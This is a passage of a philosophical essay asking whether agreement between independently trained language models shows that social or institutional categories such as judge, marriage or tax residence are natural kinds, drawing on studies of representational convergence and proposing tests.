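*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) found that models and people differed most on a few aspects of word meaning, including the social one. The researchers recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories in Mandarin and of 22 people listening to the recording. Another 20 people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, including space, time, emotion, animacy (being alive or an agent) and socialness, which covers interaction between people, groups and social norms. People gave *marriage* the highest average socialness rating, 6 out of 7, and *closet* one of the lowest.

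Hong and colleagues used the ratings to predict the listeners' brain activity from the speaker's, after accounting for the sounds of speech. Overall, every model's ratings predicted it about as well as people's ratings did. Models and people differed in how the ten dimensions related to one another and in what each dimension contributed. The researchers conclude that models and people diverge most on animacy, emotion and socialness, and suggest that these depend on experience that text doesn't provide.

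The evidence is weaker for socialness than for emotion or animacy. Hong and colleagues tested whether adding a model's ratings on one dimension improved predictions that already used all ten human ratings. Emotion ratings improved the predictions for all five models. Socialness ratings did so only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and not for GPT-4.1, which Hong and colleagues rank as the most capable. More capable models also agreed better with people's socialness ratings, but there was no clear trend for emotion or animacy. All five models are now old, so the gap in socialness may well have narrowed further.

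An improvement in this test means that the model's ratings matched some of the listeners' brain activity that the average human ratings did not. The result therefore shows that the two sets of ratings differ, but it does not establish which set is closer to what the listeners understood.

The study also did not examine the models' activations. A model can rate *marriage* as very social, as people do, without being able to tell a valid marriage from a void one. A friendly chat would also rate high on socialness as the raters understood it, because it involves other people, but it creates no institutional fact.

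### Text from different periods

Social practices change over time as well as between countries, and researchers have used static word vectors to follow some of these changes. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) compared vectors from American text of different decades with census records. The association between occupation words and women changed along with the share of women in those jobs. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) studied class in twentieth-century books. The markers of class kept changing, but its broad dimensions stayed fairly stable, except that education became closely linked to wealth.

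These results fit the view that social categories can support reliable inferences for a few decades and then change. But a shift in the vectors could reflect a change in the category or only a change in what people write about it. The vectors of words for natural kinds shift too. The chemical element gold has not changed since 1900, but the associations of the word *gold* may well have shifted when governments stopped backing their currencies with it. Showing that social concepts are less stable than natural ones would require measuring both over the same decades, which neither of these studies was designed to do. The small model that Mahran and Simbeck trained on 37 novels can't be used to measure change either, because there is no matching model from another period.

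### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies compares a broad set of institutional concepts with a matched set of natural ones across independently trained language models. The table lists that comparison and four others that would help separate the effects of law, language and time.

| What would vary | What would stay the same |
|---|---|
| Whether the concept is institutional or natural | Frequency, concreteness, ambiguity and generality of the words |
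| The language a model learns from | The law, as with German, French and Italian texts about Switzerland |
| The law | The language, as with French texts from France and Senegal |
| The period the text comes from | The country and the language |
| Whether people or models make the judgments | The concepts and the task |

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan came closest to the second, but the communities whose languages they compared also differed in law and culture. The studies of historical text came closest to the fourth, but they tracked stereotypes and class rather than a change in a legal rule.

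Marriage in the Netherlands would be a good test of such a change. A researcher could train two models with the same design and amount of text, one on Dutch text from before 2001 and the other on Dutch text from after it. The words nearest to *huwelijk* (marriage) might hardly differ between the two models. But the first model should answer no when asked whether two women can marry in the Netherlands, and the second should answer yes. Both models should give the same answer when asked whether a dolphin is a mammal.

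## Whether agreement between models shows that a social kind is natural

Suppose that comparisons like these showed many models agreeing closely on some social concept, such as *judge*. Someone who took this as evidence that judges are a natural kind could argue as follows:

1. Separately trained models share structure for *judge*.
2. The best explanation is structure in the world, rather than shared text, similar designs or the way researchers measure agreement.
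3. That structure is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together.
4. So *judge* picks out a natural kind.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a broader version of this argument as part of a popular narrative in machine learning, which holds that networks that do the same tasks as people must have developed the same concepts. On this view, human concepts, including natural kinds, arise from solving prediction problems efficiently. Freiesleben doubts this and concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use. For instance, one network distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background of the photographs. Other networks trained on the same photographs could well learn the same rule, and their agreement would then reflect where people photograph wolves more than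 any feature of the animals.

The first premise has little direct support for institutional concepts, since hardly anyone has compared models on them. Even for ordinary text, researchers disagree about which structure models share. Gröger and colleagues found that agreement on neighbours held up better after calibration than agreement on the overall layout. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse, with strong agreement on the overall layout and weaker agreement on neighbours. The other premises matter more because they would be in doubt even if every model agreed perfectly.

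### The natural abstraction hypothesis

One reason to expect agreement is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Wentworth starts from physical systems. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, chaos soon wipes out almost everything about where they started. What remains is their total energy, their number and the volume of the box, which is all that anyone far away needs for predicting the box's effects. In symbols, if *X* is the full state of a system, *Y* is something far away and *f*(*X*) is a short summary, then

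P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *f*(*X*)),

so anyone who knows *f*(*X*) gains nothing from the rest of *X*.

The hypothesis is that most physical systems have such summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth regards this as an empirical claim and proposed to test it by simulating systems in detail, computing their summaries and checking which are learned by trained models. The tools for this test did not exist at the time.

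Institutions fit the formula surprisingly well. A prison governor needs to know the length of a prisoner's sentence and that a court passed it, but not the judge's tone. The governor can ignore the tone because the law makes it irrelevant, not because of chaos. So a category can be an excellent summary, which any good predictor would learn, just because people have organised their dealings around it, even if its members share nothing else for scientists to discover.

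Wentworth also distinguishes the things people value from human values themselves. People care about trees, cars and other people rather than the quantum states of particles. Wentworth thinks the things people care about are probably natural abstractions, but is less certain about human values. Two systems could agree on what a promise is and when someone has broken one, but disagree about how much that matters. Models might likewise agree on what *fairness* applies to, such as queues and prizes, but not on what is fair.

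In a later essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and David Lorell treat a person's values as the consistent valuation that best accounts for the reward signals in that person's brain. They concede that the signals might not fit any such valuation. Even if the signals do fit one, it belongs to one person, so their account gives no reason to expect all models to find a single moral standard.

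### Where the agreement comes from

The work on calibration and untrained models showed that measurement and design can produce some of the agreement. Usama and Chang attribute the agreement that remains after training to shared design and the shared statistics of language, and deny that it is evidence of a common model of reality. They also found the most agreement on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. This makes it harder to treat agreement as a sign that models represent the world correctly, although models could share an accurate representation of a problem and still fail to solve it.

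Shared text is harder to rule out as an explanation for agreement between models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can obtain completely independent training data for models of today's size. It calls models "independently trained" if they differ in design, training goals and the selection of data, even if some of their sources overlap. It responds to the worry about shared data by arguing that vision and language models also share structure, although they learn from different kinds of data.

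That reply has some force for dogs but much less for judges, because a photograph of a judge looks the same as a photograph of an actor playing one. The first person is a judge because of an appointment, which a photograph can record only by showing a document.

Comparing languages is a better way to separate sources. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that brain activity in native speakers of three languages is aligned along shared conceptual features, and that models trained on different languages also converge. The researchers suspect that people who learn different languages form similar concepts because they learn them in a shared world. This is plausible for rivers and hands, but ideas about contracts have also spread through copying. Drafters of civil codes in southern Europe and Latin America borrowed heavily from the French code of 1804,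 so French and Spanish models could agree about contracts partly because of one influential text.

Models can agree even when their training data describes nothing. In experiments by Doshi and colleagues, models trained on sentences from such artificial languages came to share neighbours. Their theory attributes the agreement to hidden structure in the data, and it also accounts for the greater similarity between languages with similar structures. Whether this hidden structure matches anything outside the data is a separate question.

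Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* that models of every kind converge on the structure of language. They start with a captioned picture and find the captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. They then take the pictures that go with those captions and check whether the starting picture is among their nearest neighbours in a vision model. The search succeeded 57.7% of the time on average, compared with 56.6% when they used the vision model first and the language model second.

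If they were right, the structure that models share would belong to language rather than to a neutral reality, which would support the rival explanation. But the gap is tiny. Zhang and colleagues found a larger one (72.0% against 67.4%) between pictures and three-dimensional scans, with no language model involved. Their simulations also produced a gap just from packing one set of items more tightly than the other, so the result may have little to do with language in particular.

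Even when models genuinely agree, it can be unclear what their shared state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose the same brain state occurs when someone sees a dog and when they see a horse in poor light. Its causes alone don't settle whether it means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Similarly, a model's state for "judge" may go with judges, with talk about judges and with courtroom vocabulary. These occur together in most text, so two models could share exactly the same state without settling which of these it represents. Like Williams, Landau and Keren recommend looking at how the model uses the state. Without that, they think, the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

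### Witches, phlogiston and unicorns

If shared training text is enough to make models agree, they should also agree on concepts that refer to nothing. *Unicorn* should be near *horse*, *horn* and *myth* in any model trained on enough English. Models should also agree on *phlogiston*, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed was released when things burned.

Wentworth and Lorell's essay explains why such concepts are worth learning. Harry Potter does not exist, but the books and films are much easier to predict for someone who treats them as depictions of the same boy. A reader of the essay objected that nobody can explain this pattern without mentioning an author. The objection further weakens the argument from agreement. Models agree about Harry Potter because of something in the world, namely J. K. Rowling and the people who copied and discussed her books, but none of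 them is Harry Potter. The second premise could therefore be true of an empty concept.

A map can also show a fictional place. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study whose title states that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Models that recovered the same map from the novel would agree about where its places are, even though those places don't exist.

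Empty concepts matter because they set the value of agreement as evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement | natural kind) / P(agreement | not a natural kind).

Suppose that models agreed on 90% of natural kinds and on 85% of categories that are not natural kinds. Someone who began with even odds that judges are a natural kind, and then learned that models agree about judges, would multiply those odds by 0.90/0.85 and reach a probability of 51%. If models agreed on only 20% of the other categories, the probability would rise to 82%. These rates are invented, and no study appears to have measured the real ones. A study that compares models only on real things can't measure how often they agree on categories that are not natural kinds.

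A defender could reply that models classify unicorns as fictional. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested this with 96 entities, pairing each fictional one with a real one of the same type, such as a mineral with a mineral. The researchers asked models whether each entity was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers. For the real entities, every model gave "real" an average probability of about 95%. So perhaps the argument should apply only to concepts that models treat as real.

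That would deal with unicorns, but not with errors that a whole society shares. A model trained on chemistry from 1750 would presumably classify phlogiston as real. Landau and Keren point out that the original paper on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis links convergence between models to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories reveal more and more of the world's structure. The standard citation for that view is a 1981 paper in which the philosopher Larry Laudan attacked it. He listed theories, including the phlogiston theory, that had been successful in their day although their central terms referred to nothing.

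*About the Unreal* (2025) offers a different reply. It treats talk of non-existent things as being about combinations of classes that do exist, so a sentence about Sherlock Holmes using cocaine is partly about cocaine. Agreement between models on *unicorn* could then reflect real facts about horses and horns. This may be right, but it doesn't make unicorns a kind. This approach also suggests that models could agree on *judge* because they agree on people, robes and laws, even if judges have nothing else in common.

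*Witch* is more complicated than the other two. The concept is empty in the sense that nobody could raise storms by magic, but the tens of thousands of people whom courts in early modern Europe convicted as witches did have things in common. In many regions most were women, often poor, who had quarrelled with their neighbours. The habits of accusers and courts produced this cluster, which varied from place to place. In Iceland, nearly all the people executed were men. Models might therefore agree on *witch* because of a real social category, even though the texts they learned from explain it by magic.

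The French jurist Jean Bodin made an early version of the argument from agreement in 1580. Suspects in witch trials in distant towns had confessed to similar meetings with the devil, and Bodin treated the similarity as evidence that the meetings had happened. Historians attribute much of the similarity to interrogators who had read the same manuals and asked the same leading questions.

### Residence after 183 days

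Some categories clearly refer to something but exist by decree. Many countries treat a person who spends at least 183 days there in a year as resident for tax, often alongside other tests. If a country used only this test, models that had read its tax guides should agree very well on who is resident and what follows from residence. Yet people who stayed 182 days would hardly differ from those who stayed 183, except in what the law required of them.

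A defender might say that the tax office is the mechanism that holds the cluster together, but this fits paying tax better than owing it. Anyone who stays 183 days owes the tax, even if no official notices, because the legislature linked the two, as it linked residence and swimming in Khalidi's example. Whether the person pays depends on audits, penalties and conscience, so economists could discover a lot about payment.

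The rule can also create patterns that nobody decreed. Travel records would probably show wealthy visitors leaving just before the limit, and perhaps a group of people with several homes and expensive advisers. That group might be a modest natural kind on Boyd's account, but it consists largely of people who avoid becoming resident, so its members differ from those of the legal category.

Agreement between models doesn't show that a mechanism holds a social kind's properties together, since a statute can make them appear together in text just as reliably. The concept *judge* has properties linked in each way, and an overall similarity score combines the two.

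### Text as part of the institution

Language helps hold together the cluster of properties that judges share. Statutes create the office, letters of appointment fill it, and written judgments bind the parties. The objection from shared text depends on text only reporting on its subject, which is true for gold but not for judges. If models agreed on *judge* because they learned from the same statutes, they would agree partly because of the institution itself. The shared text would then be partly evidence of structure in the world, rather than a competing explanation for the agreement.

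This is the best reply the argument's defenders have, but it works only for some texts. Novels and news stories about judges don't bind anyone, and they are far more common in training data than letters of appointment. Wording also doesn't give a text its force, since if a bill fails by one vote and an identical bill passes the next year, only the second becomes law.

In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) give the most ambitious version of this reply. They describe how a child learns fairness by linking effort with reward, then starts to call things unfair, and so slightly changes what fairness means to others. They call the whole system of such shared meanings the social totality, and think all text taken together models it very well. A language model trained on enough text would then grasp fairness, gender and race "in concept" before anyone trains it to behave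 well. They admit that this depends on representative data, and that the data miss cultures with strong oral traditions.

Pock and colleagues use gender as their clearest case of a category whose truth lies in language, because guessing someone's gender from their appearance leads to misgendering. But if a person's own word settles the matter, the authority belongs to that person and not to text in general, where most writing about gender is about someone other than the writer.

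Their account also gives little help with natural kinds, even if it is right about grasping concepts. They deliberately set aside whether words have real referents. On their account, *Hamlet* means the experiences people connect with the name, and *fairness* works the same way, so the account can't be used to separate real kinds from empty ones. Pock and colleagues also hold that a single, unified conception of a value is unattainable, because each value has a history of conflict. On that view, a model that captured fairness perfectly would have captured a long argument about it rather than a stable cluster of properties.

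Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about institutions. They accept Searle's view that language helps to create institutional facts, but argue that the meaning of "I sentence you to ten years" depends on who speaks, with what authority and with what consequences. These are part of the situation, not the words, and training treats a court ruling and a forum post about sentencing alike, as text to predict. They add that democratic institutions are poorly represented in the data. Proceedings of the European Parliament make up less than 1% of the Pile, a well-known training corpus, and its curators left out the US Congressional Record because it contained racist and xenophobic material.

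The difficulty is real but overstated, because text contains evidence of the situation in which it was written. A published ruling includes the court, the date and the judge's name, and later documents report an appeal or a prison term, whereas no such documents follow a forum post. A model could therefore learn to treat the two differently by predicting what comes next, but only experiments can show whether it does.

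The experiment by Ceresa and Ceresa does not show whether agreement between models means that a social kind is natural. They gave three models 100 everyday situations, such as a child falling in a park, and told them to respond as one kind of person or another. For social role, the two kinds were a "communal" and an "independent" person. They used the differences in activations to find a direction, then placed 35 new situations along it, this time without telling the models what kind of person to respond as. On this scale, 0 means independent and 1 means communal.

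| | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role (communal or independent) | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Relationship (accountable or independent) | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Honesty (honest or dishonest) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The paper's results do not establish its conclusion that models have the vocabulary of civic life without its governing structure. *Communal* is not an office, and the situations deliberately contained no institutional vocabulary, so a model could score 0 for role and still distinguish perfectly between a judge's sentence and a stranger's opinion. The comparison between role and honesty is also loose, because the honesty scores come from different prompts.

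All three models scored almost the same for role. Ceresa and Ceresa attribute this agreement to web text and later training, and do not conclude that people are independent by nature. Anyone who accepts that explanation needs a reason to explain agreement differently when models agree about judges.

### Looping effects and constructed kinds

People, unlike quarks, can also change in response to how they are described, even without any official act. Hacking calls the resulting feedback a looping effect. His best-known case is multiple personality, which doctors rarely diagnosed before the 1970s. As clinicians, memoirs and television described it, more people came to have it, and they reported more personalities each. Clinicians then revised their descriptions to fit the new patients.

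Hacking concluded that such categories are moving targets, so text from different decades may describe different people under the same name. A model trained on all of it could learn an average that was true at no time, and other models could learn the same average. Pock and colleagues mention another loop, in which text that models generate ends up in the training data of later models. Later models might then agree about a category partly because they were trained on earlier models' descriptions of it.

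Loops can also keep a category stable. In *The Construction of Human Kinds* (2016), Mallon argues that common knowledge of a social role can have this effect. Suppose employers expect women to leave work when they have children, and so offer them less training. A woman who knows this has less reason to stay, and each departure seems to confirm the expectation. The expectation helps produce the pattern, and would do so just as well if everyone wrongly attributed the pattern to biology.

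The philosopher Sally Haslanger gives a different account of constructed kinds. In *Gender and Race* (2000), she defines women, roughly, as people whom others subordinate because of real or imagined bodily features taken as evidence of a female role in reproduction. Katharine Jenkins and others have objected that this definition excludes some trans women. Haslanger aimed to identify a category that helps explain injustice, rather than to report what most speakers mean by "woman".

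Haslanger also distinguishes a manifest concept, the one people think they are using, from an operative concept, the one their practice follows. A school handbook may define lateness as arriving after the bell, while teachers mark pupils late only if they miss the start of the lesson. Models trained on handbooks would agree on the handbook's definition, but a researcher would have to watch the teachers to learn which pupils get into trouble for being late.

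For both Mallon and Haslanger, then, a social category can be a real cluster with a real mechanism even if most text describes it wrongly. If different models all described women as caring by nature, their outputs might reflect a real difference in who does unpaid care, together with a false explanation of it learned from text. Their agreement would be some evidence that the cluster exists, but no evidence that the explanation is true.

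Whether such a cluster counts as natural depends on the definition of a natural kind. Boyd's account allows it because the causes that hold a cluster together can be social. Freiesleben describes natural kinds as existing independently of human goals, which would rule it out however well models agreed. Agreement between models can therefore support the claim that judges are a natural kind only under Boyd's account or one close to it.

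### When models disagree

Disagreement between models doesn't show that a kind isn't natural, either. Weak models often disagree because they have learned little, as the low-scoring models in Xu and colleagues' study did about ordinary objects. A lack of text has the same effect. Models could easily disagree about an isotope that few people have written about, even though isotopes are among the clearest natural kinds.

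Models may also disagree because they learned from different parts of the world. In Wentworth's example, people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they recognise it as a distinct thing once they are somewhere snowy. Social categories can be local in the same way. If models trained on French and Senegalese texts disagreed about marriage, each might accurately represent a stable local institution.

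There can also be several good ways to group the same things. A fisherman and a geneticist may group sea animals differently, and both groupings support predictions. Models trained for different tasks could group things differently for the same reason.

Some real kinds may not correspond to any human word. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates whether models share a distinction from whether people can understand it. Two models might converge on a distinction that no human concept describes. Freiesleben cites evidence that image networks use predictive textures that people do not. Comparing models only on words like *judge* will miss such cases, so a lack of agreement on familiar words doesn't show that the models lack shared structure.

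Disagreement between models is more informative when the models are capable, were trained on plenty of text about the category, and agree on comparable concepts. If they all agreed on *judge*, *nurse* and *teacher* but not on *intellectual*, the simplest explanation would be that writers use *intellectual* in different ways. That would be evidence against the word referring to a single stable cluster, though it might still refer to two or three.

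### Three tests

Researchers could compare models trained on separate sources, check predictions about properties nobody has yet written about, and change a rule. The table lists the expected results for four concepts if the objections above are right.

| | *gold* | *judge* | resident for tax | *unicorn* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do models with separate sources agree? | yes | largely, where the institutions are similar | only where the rules are similar | only where the sources share a legend |
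| Does membership predict new findings? | yes | probably, for some properties | rarely, apart from reactions to the rule | there is nothing to measure |
| What does a change in the law change? | nothing about the metal | powers at once, habits slowly if at all | who is resident at once, travel later | nothing |

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) shows that it is practical to train models on separate sources and compare them. The researchers trained two BERT models on 2 billion words each to find out what difference fiction makes. The models guessed hidden words in Wikipedia articles about equally well (65% and 63%), but the gap was larger for some types of word than for others.

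A test of agreement about *judge* could train one model on court records and another on letters and diaries by people who had dealt with courts. Random halves of one web corpus would not be independent enough, because both would contain copies of the same articles. A third model could be trained only on novels. If it agreed with the other two as closely as they agreed with each other, literary convention would be enough to produce the agreement. The test should also include *witch* and *unicorn*, to estimate how often models agree about a concept when there is no natural kind behind it, a rate that Bayes' rule requires.

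Two recent methods would make the comparison more precise. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits* compares one model's arrangement of intact texts with another model's arrangement of altered versions of them. If removing words like *robe* and *court* destroyed the agreement on *judge*, but changing who had the power to decide a case did not affect it, the agreement would depend on vocabulary. Doshi and colleagues propose subtracting from each layer whatever the previous layer already predicts, which leaves the information that the layer has newly computed. Their theory predicts that this information matches better across languages than the full activations do.

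The most convincing comparison would use a model trained without text, for example on calendars, payments and travel records with all job titles removed. If that model put most judges in one group, the way people write about judges could not explain the grouping.

**New properties.** A natural kind should support conclusions about properties that nobody has examined yet. A researcher could ask several models what judges will turn out to be like in some respect, then run the first survey on it. The survey has to come after the models' training data ends, so that the answer can't be in the text, and the property must not follow from a rule. Let *E*₀ be the average error when predicting the property from a person's age, income, education and region, and *E*₁ the error after adding whether the person is a judge. The gain is

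*E*₀ − *E*₁.

If the gain is clearly above zero for many unrelated properties, judges have more in common than their backgrounds and the law would explain. The survey should also include prosecutors and professors, because the useful category might be senior professionals in general. For tax residence, the obvious comparison is between people who stayed 182 days and people who stayed 183.

The gain is direct evidence about the category, and a researcher could calculate it without a language model. If agreement between models proved to predict the gain across many categories, researchers could use it to identify quickly which categories deserve a survey. Nobody appears to have tested whether agreement predicts the gain.

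Suppose a prompt states that the limit for tax residence has fallen from 183 days to 150, and then describes someone who stayed 160. A model that represents the rule should classify the person as resident and owing tax, but its predictions about their accent or friends should not change. For the following year, it should predict that visitors will start leaving before day 150. The internal readings for these properties should follow the same pattern. If the prompt instead states that parliament has halved the density of gold, a model that represents gold correctly should predict that the metal will weigh the same as before.

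Real reforms allow the same test on the category itself. In 1940, Missouri replaced elections with appointment for some of its judges, and other American states later made similar changes. From then on, new judges lacked the properties that the old rule had fixed, such as having won an election. If they are as guarded about pending cases as the elected judges were, something other than the method of selection keeps them that way, perhaps legal training or the risk of having a decision overturned.
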